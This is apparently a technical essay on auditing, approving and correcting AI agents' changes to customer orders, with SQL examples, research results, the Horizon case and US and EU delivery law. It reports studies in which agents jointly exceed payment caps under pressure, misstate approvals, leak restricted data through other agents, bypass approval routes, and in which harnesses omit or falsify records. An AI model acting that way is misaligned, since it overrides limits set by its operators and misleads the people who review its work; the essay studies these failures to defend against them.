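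Write-once storage prevents changes rather than revealing them, by refusing to overwrite or delete a file until a set period ends. For logs that a company must keep for legal reasons, AWS recommends the "compliance" mode of its Object Lock feature, in which even the account's main administrator can't shorten the period. If someone rebuilt the chain, the original would still be there, and comparing the two would show the difference. Write-once storage can't protect an entry that never arrives, so a company should also number its entries and check for gaps.

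### Write-once storage or an audit trail under rule 17a-4

For many years, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers and dealers that kept their business records electronically to use write-once storage. Their working systems changed records all the time, so firms often ran a separate archive just to satisfy the rule.

An amendment adopted in October 2022 lets firms choose a second method. A firm may keep its records in a system that allows changes if it also keeps an audit trail of every modification and deletion, including the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. The trail must allow the firm to recreate the original record. The rule doesn't apply to an ordinary seller of furniture or machine parts, but such a company faces the same choice.

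| | Write-once storage | Audit-trail alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Promise moves from 12 to 19 May | The company stores a new file beside the old one | The order may change, but the trail must preserve both dates |
| Recovering 12 May | Open the original file | Reconstruct it from the trail |
| Fixing a typing error | Add another file, since nobody can edit the first | Edit the record and log the edit |
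| Main weakness | Staff work in another system, which may differ from the archive | The trail proves little if it is incomplete or an administrator can edit it |

The audit-trail method suits an order system better because salespeople and agents update orders all day. The method doesn't specify how to protect the trail itself. Write-once storage suits this because a finished log entry never needs to change. A company could keep orders and promises in its normal database and copy each log entry to write-once storage within seconds.

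### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist later changes. The last column adds what an administrator might still do at each level.

| Level | Protection | What an administrator might still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No means of verification | Edit any entry unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes connect them | Edit the underlying files without breaking any link |
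| 2: hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it | Rebuild the chain, if nobody else holds its latest hash |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can verify signatures without relying on the original system | Delete the latest entries, or re-sign a false history with a stolen key |

The scale doesn't cover who holds the key or whether anyone outside has a copy. A level 2 log whose latest hash goes to an auditor every hour may be better evidence than a level 3 log whose administrator also controls the signing key.

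Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues survey have tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. One hash-chains its records, but those records cover a model's training and release, not a running agent's tool calls. The survey includes safety benchmarks and governance proposals that were not designed to produce evidence, so the low count is a better guide to research on agents than to companies' own systems.

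Added delay is a poor reason to stop at level 0. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. The same group built Aegis, and no outside team has yet repeated the test.

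### A second writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 programs that developers use to run coding agents and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the program. Three kept an append-only log, but each program wrote its own. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

The researchers then compared what five of these programs recorded with what had happened. Each program passes messages between a model and its tools and writes the record of the run. The programs worked on 14 small software-repair tasks, twice per task, with models from up to three companies. The researchers kept a second record, called a ledger, outside each program. One part of the ledger logged every message to and from the model, and another logged every process that started and every file that changed.

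Software compared the ledger with the program's record. Messages that appeared only in the ledger had been omitted from the program's record, and those that appeared only in the program's record were either invented or altered versions of real messages.

The comparison found that 33 of 365 records that nobody had tampered with would still mislead a reader, because the program had dropped something the model wrote or had labelled its own text as the model's.

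| Program | Records compared | Misleading records |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 84 | 31 |
| aider | 84 | 2 |
| mini-swe-agent | 85 | 0 |
| cline | 56 | 0 |
| opencode | 56 | 0 |

Most of SWE-agent's mismatches occurred because it didn't record replies that it rejected. It accepts one tool call at a time, so when a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected them all and requested a single call. It recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the record, and 19 of 28 runs had at least one missing call. SWE-agent hadn't carried out the rejected calls, so the record omitted attempted actions but no changes to files. An order system with the same fault would lose the evidence that an agent had tried to change a promised date.

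Dai and colleagues also tested whether a hash chain would expose a program that writes falsehoods from the start. They added a chain to aider's record and modified the program. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a claim, which the model had never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but the comparison with the ledger exposed every falsehood.

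The chain cannot detect a false entry, because *H* takes whatever entry the program supplies. If an agent's software writes "customer agreed by phone" when nobody has called, the chain protects that sentence just as it would a true one. It can show that the sentence has been there since 9 May, which may make the false claim more convincing.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for an audit log. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and showed both versions, separately, to three language models and a panel of 20 people. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. The panel, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals.

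For the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The software then caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about invented or altered messages in 84 untouched records. Against an attacker that knew the rules, it missed all 35 forgeries that repeated a genuine sentence but caught all 65 that contained new text. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 forgeries in a second round.

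A second writer is most useful when it records close to the event, because a program can also give the model false information, which then appears in the messages. In another experiment, the researchers' code replaced a failed test result with a pass before the model saw it, so the message log contained the same false result as the program's record. But the operating system had logged that the test process ended with an error, which exposed the replacement in all 11 runs where it occurred.

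The ledger also requires trust in its owner, who can empty the database table or remove its protection against updates and deletions. Each row's hash leaves out the time, so the owner could also change the time without breaking the chain. The model supplier's stored copies of the calls provided an independent check. They exactly matched the ledger for all 708 model calls in the strictest test, but in later runs with cline and opencode, the supplier returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

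The experiments cover coding tasks of at most seven minutes, not customer orders. But an order desk has more potential second writers. The database can log the change to order 1042 separately from the agent's software, the email server keeps the confirmation, and the phone system shows whether anyone called the customer on 7 May. A call record can't establish what the customer agreed to, but if there is no record of a call, that is a good reason to ask about the change.

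### Branch accounts that others could change

The UK Post Office's Horizon system showed what can happen when one side controls both the accounts and the evidence about them. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, began using this sales and accounting system, operated by the technology company Fujitsu, in 2000. When a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. According to Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*, the Post Office wrongly prosecuted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2013.

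Alan Bates and other subpostmasters sued. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court ruling on the system's reliability, Fraser (2019) accepted evidence that 22 software faults had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. He also examined who could change those accounts from outside a branch. Fujitsu's design gave its support staff permission to read the branch database, with a more powerful role available temporarily for emergencies. In practice, all of these staff had the more powerful role until 2012, and the experts on both sides agreed that it let them do whatever they wanted. In an internal note on the problem, Fujitsu wrote that its customer, the Post Office, was "not aware of this problem or change."

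According to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment* in the Post Office's files, the judge found that Fujitsu could alter or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. There were no logs of this access before 2009, and until 2015 the logs showed only when users logged on and off. The judge concluded from the surviving evidence that Fujitsu had probably used its access about once a day over the life of the system.

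Investigators have traced the false shortfalls largely to software errors rather than to these edits. But because of the missing logs, a subpostmaster accused of taking money could not show that someone else had altered the branch's figures remotely, and the Post Office could not reliably rule it out.

Even a good log is of little use if its readers have already decided whom to blame. In 2017, a customer paid £100 to top up an account. The connection failed, Horizon displayed a success message anyway, and the clerk had to repeat the top-up. The branch's account lost £200. The log recorded "Top Up Unsuccessful" and, about five seconds later, "Top Up Successful". Fujitsu's staff still listed user error as a possible cause, but Fraser found no basis for that in the log.

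The subpostmasters had little evidence of their own. They could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and Horizon gave them no way to record that they disputed a figure. The Post Office could request more detailed data, but only through Fujitsu, whose staff could make the changes in question.

The Court of Appeal later reviewed the convictions of 42 people in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (Holroyde, 2021) and quashed those of 39. The public inquiry's report of July 2025, which Eastern Eye quotes, concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as it used the original version of Horizon.

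A company that hires a supplier to run its order agents could be in a similar position. If the supplier's engineers can edit both order 1042 and the log, the company can't prove what it promised, and the customer can't prove that the date changed. Sending the log to storage that the supplier doesn't control would help the company, but the customer needs a separate copy of the promise and every revision.

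The company also has to decide how long to keep the log. AWS suggests one to seven years for compliance logs, depending on the applicable rules. Even seven years would have been too short for Horizon. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, police hope to send their files to prosecutors by early 2028, 28 years after branches began using the system. Few late deliveries will lead to such a long case, but a company should suspend the deletion of log entries for any order in dispute.

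## Authorisation: who may change a promise

The log entry for order 1042 cites approval A-311 for the move from 12 May to 19 May. This shows that the change was authorised only if the approver had the right to allow it and the approval covers only this change.

### Permission and authority

Permission is the technical ability to perform an operation. Authority is the right, given by the company or the customer, to make a particular change. An agent whose account can add revisions has permission to postpone order 1042 by a week or by a year, but its authority to do so depends on what the company has delegated to it and what the customer has accepted. The customer has authority to accept a later date but no permission to write to the company's database.

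A company can give the agent limited authority to change promises. For example, it might let the agent record a postponement of up to two days if the customer asked for it. A useful limit specifies the kind of change allowed, the maximum total delay, the orders covered and when the authority expires.

A responsible employee can decide what the company is willing to offer, but can't accept a new date on the customer's behalf. The employee should be able to judge whether the new date is realistic, and their own results shouldn't depend on the on-time rate.

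The customer can accept or refuse a later date, or ask for one. The company needs to know that it is dealing with the right person. For a business customer, that may be the buyer rather than whoever answers the phone.

Many changes need authority from more than one of them:

| Change to order 1042 | Authority needed |
|---|---|
| The current estimate moves to 19 May | The agent's, within its limits |
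| The customer asks for delivery on 14 May instead of 12 May | The customer's, with the agent recording it within its limits |
| The company wants to deliver on 19 May | An employee's to offer the date and the customer's to accept it |
| The customer asks for delivery on 10 May after all | An employee's, because a request alone does not bind the company |

### From proposal to commit

For order 1042, the change to 19 May could go through these steps:

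1. On 6 May, the agent reads the supplier's message, moves the current estimate to 19 May and proposes that date as a new promise. The proposal sits in its own table and leaves the promise alone.
2. Ordinary code checks that the order is open, that revision 1 is still the latest promise and that 19 May is no earlier than the estimate. The delay is seven days and the agent's limit is two, so the code sends the proposal to a service manager.
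3. The manager reads the supplier's message and issues approval A-311, which allows the company to offer 19 May and to record it if the customer accepts.
4. On 7 May, a salesperson phones the customer, who accepts.
5. On 9 May, the agent asks the database to commit the change. The database checks the approval against the record again, because either could have changed since 6 May.

The manager decides before the phone call because the company has made a new commitment as soon as the salesperson says "19 May", so a refusal on 9 May would come too late. Splitting the work between the agent and the manager also applies Clark and Wilson's separation of duties.

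An approval that just says "delay approved" would be easy to reuse. A-311 needs four terms, and leaving out any of them creates an opening:

| Missing term | How an agent could misuse A-311 |
|---|---|
| Order number | It cites the approval to postpone order 1077 as well |
| Revision to be replaced | The customer and another employee settle on 15 May, and the agent then moves that promise to 19 May |
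| New date | It records 26 May, since the manager allowed "a later date" |
| Expiry time | The customer refuses 19 May, and on 13 May the agent uses the old approval to replace the date the company has just missed |

The database can enforce all four:

```sql
CREATE TABLE approvals (
  approval_ref  text PRIMARY KEY,
  order_id      integer NOT NULL,
  replaces      integer NOT NULL,
  new_date      date NOT NULL,
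  expires_at    timestamptz NOT NULL,
  approved_by   text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  FOREIGN KEY (order_id, replaces)
    REFERENCES promises (order_id, revision)
);

CREATE PROCEDURE commit_revision(
  p_approval text, p_told_on date, p_reason text, p_operation uuid)
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp
AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO promises (order_id, revision, promised_date, told_on,
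                        reason, approval_ref, supersedes, operation_id)
  SELECT order_id, replaces + 1, new_date, p_told_on,
         p_reason, approval_ref, replaces, p_operation
  FROM approvals
  WHERE approval_ref = p_approval AND expires_at > now();
  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Approval % does not exist or has expired', p_approval;
  END IF;
END;
$$;
```

The agent supplies the approval's reference, and the procedure copies the order number and the new date from the approval. Nobody can use approval A-311 twice, because it always produces revision 2 of order 1042, and the primary key allows only one. The key also blocks A-311 if another change has already created revision 2.

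The company lets the agent call this procedure but not write to either table. Only approvers may add approvals, and the service desk can no longer insert promises directly. The approval screen should show text built from the stored terms. If it shows the agent's summary instead, the manager might approve a "minor date adjustment" without noticing that the date moves by a week.

Without a separate approvals table, agents can paraphrase a statement of support until it reads as an approval. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated company workflows in which several agents pass work to one another. In one of them, a finance manager says he is personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee, which has the authority to grant it, has never received the request. Six agents then turn the discussion into summaries, a customer record, a forecast and an email.

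In 38 of 150 runs (25%), the email sent to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval. The decision's status was most often first misstated in the customer record, whose status field had four fixed options, none of which meant that one manager liked the discount. In 50 runs the record and a summary disagreed, and the agent that merged them chose the more definite version in 41 of those runs. Adding fields about the approver didn't help. The customer received a wrong email in 12 of 30 runs with the extra fields, compared with 9 of 30 without them. `commit_revision` requires a row that only an approver can create, rather than a filled-in field, which can look like a decision.

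### Routes that avoid the approver

An approval step protects a promise only if the agent cannot get the same result without it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check this by finding the smallest group of people and agents that can bring about a chosen outcome. In its banking example, a case handler with direct access to payments can compensate a client alone. If the handler can only request payments and a reviewer can only approve them, the smallest group has two members.

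For order 1042, the company has to list every way to make the on-time report measure the sale against 19 May, and judge the protection by the weakest one. Using `commit_revision` requires both the agent and the manager. But if the agent may also cancel the order and enter it again, it can get the same result alone, and requiring the manager's approval doesn't protect the original promise.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three coding agents in 13 configurations, with 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords. In the planning mode of OpenCode, one of the three, the main agent can't use the ordinary editing tool but can still run shell commands. It could therefore bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the normal mode without involving the user.

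OpenAI's Codex showed the opposite pattern. The agent could bring about almost as many outcomes in its approval mode (597) as in its "Full Access" mode (599), but 279 of the 597 required the user's approval, while none did with full access. A company that looked only at what the agent can do would miss this difference.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily add a check. If an order agent starts a helper with the same rights, either agent can now change the promised date on its own. The helper is a safeguard only if the change can't go through without it.

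### Talea: an acceptance tied to one offer

A-311 specifies the company's side of the change. The customer's acceptance needs to be specified just as precisely, especially if the customer also uses an agent. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, November 2026), a design study, describes Talea, a system for agents that make agreements between companies.

Their example is an airline that needs rooms for stranded passengers. A hotel offers 120 rooms at 640 UAE dirhams each, the airline proposes 560, and the hotel makes a final offer of 600. The agreement then takes three steps:

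1. **Offer:** The hotel's record fixes the rooms, the price, the cancellation terms and the deadline for the hotel's own decision.
2. **Accept:** The airline reserves 120 × 600 = 72,000 dirhams in its budget and sends an acceptance. The acceptance cites the offer's address and a hash of its content, so nobody can attach it to the offer at 640.
3. **Confirm:** The hotel checks the acceptance, then allocates the rooms and confirms in a single transaction. If it no longer has the rooms, it closes the offer instead.

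Each side has a gateway, a program the agent can't bypass, which checks whether the agent currently has authority. The gateway saves an authority receipt that links a hash of the action to the delegation behind it, the version of the company's policy, and the delegation's status at the time. If the company had withdrawn the agent's authority on 8 May, a later reader could tell whether a commit on 9 May relied on outdated rights. An agent that passes its task to another can pass on only the same limits or narrower ones.

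If the airline hasn't heard from the hotel by the deadline, it keeps the 72,000 dirhams reserved until it has proof that the hotel confirmed or closed the offer. The hotel may have confirmed just before the deadline, with the message still on its way, and an airline that had already spent the money on another hotel could owe both. A network failure can therefore tie up the money for some time.

Order 1042 follows the same sequence. The company offers "19 May in place of revision 1, reply by 8 May", and the customer's acceptance cites that exact offer. The company then sets aside goods from the late supply and adds revision 2. If an agent has meanwhile changed the offer to 21 May, the acceptance no longer matches and the company has to ask the customer again.

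Talea is only partly built. A test system run by a single operator passes requests between agents and stores the conversations as signed records, using a protocol built for social networks. In one exercise, an agent used the stored history to answer a follow-up question after restarting. The gateways, receipts and reservations are still proposals.

Eberhardt and Habiba checked the rules in a simplified computer model of two deals. They found no violations in three configurations with 448 to 576 possible states each. When they removed the budget check, the buyer could overspend, and when they released the money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could lose its funding. These results support the logic of the rules but provide little evidence of how they would perform in a busy company. The study also doesn't establish that the shared record works better than ordinary signed messages with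 the same controls, so a company could adopt the exact references and receipts without the rest of Talea.

A company controls its own gateway, so it can sign a receipt that misstates what its agent was allowed to do, and no protocol can prevent this. The signature still identifies who made the statement, so the other side can hold the signer to it.

### Mandates for the customer's agent

If the customer's shopping agent replies that 19 May is fine, the company has to know whether the customer authorised the agent to agree to that date. For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this problem with mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy.

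Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, illustrates the need with the example of a user who tells an agent to find a $30 shirt but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, yet nothing connects the charge to the task. The retailer accepted a valid access token, which the user may have granted weeks earlier for general use of the account.

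AP2 fills part of this gap. Its records can show the limits that the user approved and the information each participant received. But Luitel points out that the protocol doesn't establish who bears the loss when an agent exceeds those limits. It also doesn't specify how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it.

An AP2 mandate is evidence of what the user allowed. Talea uses a similar mandate for each transaction, but also ties it to one version of the offer and to money and stock that both sides have set aside. For a promised date, the tie to one version of the offer matters most. A mandate to spend up to $500 on chairs doesn't necessarily let the agent accept delivery a week late. If the mandate doesn't mention delivery, the company should ask the customer directly.

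Legislation might eventually settle some of these questions. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, it would not expressly require evidence that connects the records of different companies, the kind of evidence the buyer of the shirt lacks.

### Limits that agents exceed together

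A delegated limit can fail even if every agent obeys it. In another workflow built by Ma and colleagues, a customer contacts five agents in turn, from support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each may pay up to $20 in compensation without approval, but company policy caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter. A language model plays the customer, who asks each agent for money and doesn't mention earlier payments.

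The software did not enforce the cap, which appeared only in an employee handbook that the agents could search. The agents could look up past payments, but a lookup took six simulated minutes, and they had targets of six to ten minutes per case. A payment of $10 to $15, depending on the problem, also raised the customer's satisfaction score.

Ten models ran six times each. In 47 of the 60 runs (78%), the agents together paid more than $40, although no single payment exceeded $20. The rate ranged from two runs in six for GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol to all six for five other models.

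| | Mild pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which permitted payments exceeded the cap | 21 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Average total paid to the customer | $62.83 | $71.96 |

Strong pressure meant a more demanding prompt, a performance dashboard with consequences, and warnings from a manager. It raised the rate from 70% under mild pressure to 87%. The experiment had no condition free of incentives, so it can't show how often agents would exceed the cap without them.

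Lack of information explains only some of the overspending, because in about two thirds of the runs that exceeded the cap, the agent that crossed it could see the total already paid. In one run, the billing agent read that the customer had received $40 and paid another $10, and the service recovery agent then read $50 and paid $15. In 48 such cases, only one agent acknowledged the cap. After the researchers' repair agent changed the workflow's controls, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap, although the researchers tested the repair with only one model.

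Promised dates have the same weakness. Five agents that may each postpone an order by up to two days can together move order 1042 by 10 days, from 12 May to 22 May, without any of them using its limit twice. As with a single agent that postpones an order in small steps, the remedy is for the database to measure every new date from the original promise, whichever agent makes the change.

A shared limit is easier to enforce for dates than for payments. The revision table already holds the original date, so the database only has to subtract it from the new one. For payments, the database must keep a running total, and check and update it in a single transaction so that two agents can't both spend the same remainder. The revision number already prevents that conflict for dates.

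An agent can also get around its limits by asking another agent for help. Ma and colleagues had an employee's assistant put a planning question to a specialist agent that could read confidential records. The specialist could check who the requester was and what that person was allowed to see, but it never did so in 90 runs, and restricted information reached the employee in 70 of them. When the software passed the employee's permissions along with the question, no restricted information reached the employee in 20 new runs. An order agent limited to two days could ask a planning agent with wider rights to enter 19 May, so the database should apply the limit of whoever started the request.

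### How carefully reviewers check

There is little direct evidence on how carefully people read agents' approval requests. Chen and colleagues found that Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, needs the user's confirmation for 473 of the 552 outcomes it can bring about in its default mode, and for seven in its least restrictive mode. These figures don't measure how many of the requests users read.

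In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, a panel of 20 people caught 37% of altered records of agents' work, which gives some idea of how often a manager would catch an improper change when asked to approve it. The manager may do better because an approval request is much shorter than those records, but may do worse if they get 200 requests a day and nearly all are harmless.

Language models can also serve as reviewers, and Ma and colleagues tested what influences them. In the test, a coworker blamed an outside supplier for a system failure, but the reviewing agent could open company records that showed an internal cause. The reviewers publicly blamed the supplier in 1.7% of 120 runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 20% when it came from a vice president with power over the reviewer's staffing and evaluation.

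When reviewers misjudged the vice president's claim, it was mostly because they had not opened any of the decisive records. They opened none in 26 of 120 runs, compared with 3 of 120 for the intern's claim. Across all the runs, reviewers who opened no decisive record always reached the wrong conclusion. Human reviewers may behave differently, but two precautions are easy to take. The approver for order 1042 should not report to the manager whose punctuality figures would improve, and the approval screen should show the supplier's message itself.

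Requiring approval for every change is simple and leaves no threshold to exploit, but it gives the approver little time for each one. Suppose agents propose 1,000 revisions a week, of which 900 are short postponements that customers requested. A manager who spends one minute on each revision needs 1,000 minutes. If the 900 postponements did not need approval, the manager could spend ten minutes on each of the other 100 in the same time, enough to read the supplier's message and check that someone really called the customer.

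Approval by risk therefore seems the better choice for a company with many orders, provided that the software and not the agent rates the risk. A change to a promised date should go to a person if:

- the total delay from the original date exceeds the limit
- the old date has already passed
- the company, not the customer, wants the change
- the only evidence of the customer's consent is the agent's own note.

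The company should also have a person review a random sample of the remaining changes. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly labels its changes as customer requests could avoid review indefinitely.

### US law: when silence counts as consent

Where the law requires the customer's consent, internal approval isn't enough. In the United States, the Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule (16 CFR Part 435), which the FTC issued in 1975, governs when companies must ship most goods that customers order remotely. The FTC's *Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise* (2022) defines shipment as physically placing the goods in the carrier's possession. If the company ships on time but the carrier delivers a week late, the rule's delay procedure doesn't apply, even though the company has missed its promised delivery date.

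Suppose order 1042 comes from a US customer who has paid in advance, and the company promised to ship by 11 May for delivery on 12 May. On 6 May it learns that it can't ship until 18 May. According to the guide by the FTC, it then has to do the following:

1. Offer the customer a choice between waiting and cancelling for a full refund, reasonably soon after 6 May and no later than 11 May.
2. Give a new shipping date for which it has a reasonable basis, or admit that it can't give one and explain why.
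3. Provide a way to cancel at the company's expense, such as a toll-free number.
4. State what will happen if the customer doesn't reply.

The effect of silence depends on the length of the delay and on whether the company has postponed the order before:

| Notice | If the customer doesn't reply | What an agent should be able to record |
|---|---|---|
| First notice, with a new date at most 30 days after the original one (here, by 10 June) | The customer has consented to the new date | A revision marked "no reply to notice", with a link to the notice |
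| First notice, with a longer delay or no date | The company must cancel if it hasn't shipped within 30 days of the original date | A revision only with the customer's express consent |
| Renewed notice of a further delay | The company must cancel if it hasn't shipped by the last agreed date | A revision only with the customer's express consent |

The move from 11 to 18 May falls in the first row, so the company could ship on 18 May even if the customer never answered. If the supplier then caused another delay, the customer would have to agree to it expressly before 18 May. Otherwise the company would have to cancel the order and send the refund within seven working days, or within one billing cycle if the company itself had given the credit. A seller that doesn't send notice in time must also cancel and refund.

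A notice on the order-status page alone isn't enough if the customer may not see it in time, so an agent that only updates the page and records "customer informed" would leave the company in breach. The database should treat silence as consent only if it holds a notice sent before the old date, the notice gives a new date within 30 days, and there is no cancellation from the customer. The record should not describe silence as "customer agreed".

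The customer may cancel at any time before the goods ship, so an agent should be able to record a verified customer's cancellation without waiting for a manager. An ordinary scheduled program should cancel orders whose deadline has passed, so that these cancellations don't depend on an agent's judgement.

Silent rewriting could cause many violations. If an agent replaced 11 May with 18 May, the program that checks for late orders would not flag order 1042 or send a notice. The FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In 2020, the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle FTC allegations that it had failed to offer customers the required choice when orders were late, and had sent gift cards instead of refunds for goods it never shipped. *FTC Gets Record Settlement for Mail Order Rule Violations*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes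 the settlement as a record.

### EU law: an extra period for delivery

Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU) covers delivery in sales from businesses to consumers, meaning the transfer of physical possession or control to the consumer. The seller must deliver without undue delay and within 30 days of the contract, unless the parties agree on another time.

If the seller misses the agreed delivery date, the consumer normally has to allow an additional period that suits the circumstances, and may end the contract if the seller still does not deliver. The consumer does not have to allow extra time if the seller refuses to deliver, or if delivery by the agreed date was essential, either because of the circumstances (as with a wedding dress) or because the consumer said so before the contract was made. Once the consumer ends the contract, the seller must repay everything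 without undue delay.

Suppose a consumer in the EU placed order 1042 and never agreed to 19 May. On 13 May, the day after the missed delivery, the consumer gives the company until 20 May to deliver. The goods arrive on 18 May, so the consumer can't end the contract under this article, but national law may offer other remedies for the six-day delay.

Article 18 has no counterpart to the US rule on silence. An agent that emails a new date and gets no reply should therefore leave 12 May in force and change only the current estimate. The consumer's deadline of 20 May needs its own field because it is a last chance to deliver, not a new promise. If the consumer said before ordering that the date was essential, the order needs a marker that no agent can remove, and the agent should refer any expected delay directly to a person.

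## Correction: repairing a wrong record without hiding the repair

Rules that stop agents from overwriting promises also stop typing errors from being overwritten, such as a promise of 12 May that a clerk entered as 21 May. If the company allowed plain updates again, anyone who could fix an error could also change a promise. The company therefore needs a separate kind of entry, a correction, which records that an earlier entry misstated the facts and leaves that entry readable.

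### Four reasons to change an entry

A plain update stores a new value but not the reason for the change. The table uses order 1042 and its delivery on 18 May to show four situations that need different entries.

| Situation | Order 1042 | Entry needed | Effect on punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry never matched what the company told the customer | The confirmation email gives 12 May, and a clerk types 21 May | A correction to 12 May | From 3 days early to 6 days late |
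| The promise later changed | The customer accepts 19 May by phone on 7 May | A revision to 19 May | Still 6 days late against the original promise, and 1 day early against the new one |
| A fact became known late | On 20 May, a salesperson reports that the customer accepted 19 May on 7 May | A revision dated 7 May and recorded on 20 May | Against the latest promise, from 6 days late to 1 day early; against the original, still 6 days late |
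| Personal data must be corrected or erased | An agent has typed "customer in hospital until 17 May" as a reason | A note that the company erased the text | None |

In the third situation, the entry for 12 May was accurate, but the company didn't yet know about the second promise. Labelling the late report a correction would replace the original promise, even though the company did make it.

The `promises` table needs two more columns to tell corrections from revisions. One identifies the promise that an entry corrects, and the other refers to the evidence:

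```sql
ALTER TABLE promises
  ADD COLUMN corrects      integer,
  ADD COLUMN evidence_ref  text,
  ADD FOREIGN KEY (order_id, corrects)
    REFERENCES promises (order_id, revision),
  ADD CHECK (corrects < revision),
  ADD CHECK (corrects IS NULL OR evidence_ref IS NOT NULL);

CREATE VIEW promises_corrected AS
SELECT DISTINCT ON (order_id, coalesce(corrects, revision))
  order_id,
  coalesce(corrects, revision) AS promise_no,
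  promised_date
FROM promises
ORDER BY order_id, coalesce(corrects, revision), revision DESC;
```

The view groups each promise with its corrections and keeps the latest version. If the clerk's error came first and the customer later accepted 19 May, order 1042 would have three entries:

| Entry | Promised date | Told on | Recorded | Corrects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 May | 2 May | 2 May | – | – |
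| 2 | 12 May | 2 May | 5 May | 1 | Confirmation email of 2 May |
| 3 | 19 May | 7 May | 9 May | – | – |

The view returns two promises, 12 May and 19 May. The earlier summary counted every entry, so it would have given 21 May as the original date and reported two changes. The summary should now read from this view. A second correction of the same promise must also point to entry 1, because the view would treat a correction of entry 2 as a separate promise.

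Promises can be recorded out of order when calls are reported late. Suppose the customer had accepted 19 May in a call on 7 May, then 22 May in a call on 10 May, but the first call reached the database last. The latest entry would show 19 May, even though the latest promise was 22 May. The summary would then have to sort promises by the day the company told the customer.

### How bookkeepers, hospitals and drug companies correct records

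Bookkeepers were correcting records without hiding the correction long before databases existed. If a clerk posts the $500 invoice for order 1042 as $5,000, the clerk leaves the wrong entry in place, posts a reversing entry that repeats it with debit and credit swapped, and then posts the right amount. The customer's account adds up to 5,000 − 5,000 + 500 = $500, and an auditor can still see the mistake and its repair. Accountants also use "reversing entry" for a routine entry that undoes an estimate from the previous month, which doesn't correct an error.

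In a ledger, a correcting entry cancels the wrong amount, so anyone who adds up the column gets the right balance. Dates can't be cancelled this way, so the `corrects` column has to show which entry is being corrected. This makes the repair more fragile than in a ledger, because a program that ignores `corrects` will still take 21 May as the original promise.

Some entries should never have existed, such as a postponement that an agent wrote to the wrong customer's order. The company needs an entry that withdraws the postponement without setting a new date, just as a bookkeeper would reverse a payment posted to the wrong account without posting another one there. The view has to leave out both the postponement and the withdrawal.

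US hospitals must follow a more detailed procedure when patients ask them to change a medical record. *Amendment of protected health information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) sets out this procedure under HIPAA, the federal law on health information. A hospital that accepts the request must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform anyone it knows has the old information and may rely on it to the patient's detriment. The hospital has 60 days to act on the request, and may extend this once by up to 30 days if it explains the delay in writing.

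The hospital may refuse the request if the record is accurate and complete. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, and the hospital must link the request, the refusal and the statement to the record. Any later disclosure of the disputed information must include these documents or an accurate summary of them.

An order desk could use the same procedure when a customer insists that a salesperson promised 10 May by phone, but the confirmation email gives 12 May. The company might keep 12 May as the promise and attach the customer's statement, so that any employee or agent who opens the order sees the dispute. The UK subpostmasters had no such option in Horizon. The duty to inform others is also useful for orders, because correcting the database won't correct a May report that already lists order 1042 as early.

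21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that drug companies and others keep under the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its section *Controls for closed systems*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails and says that "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record, and the system must check that a person has the authority to alter a record.

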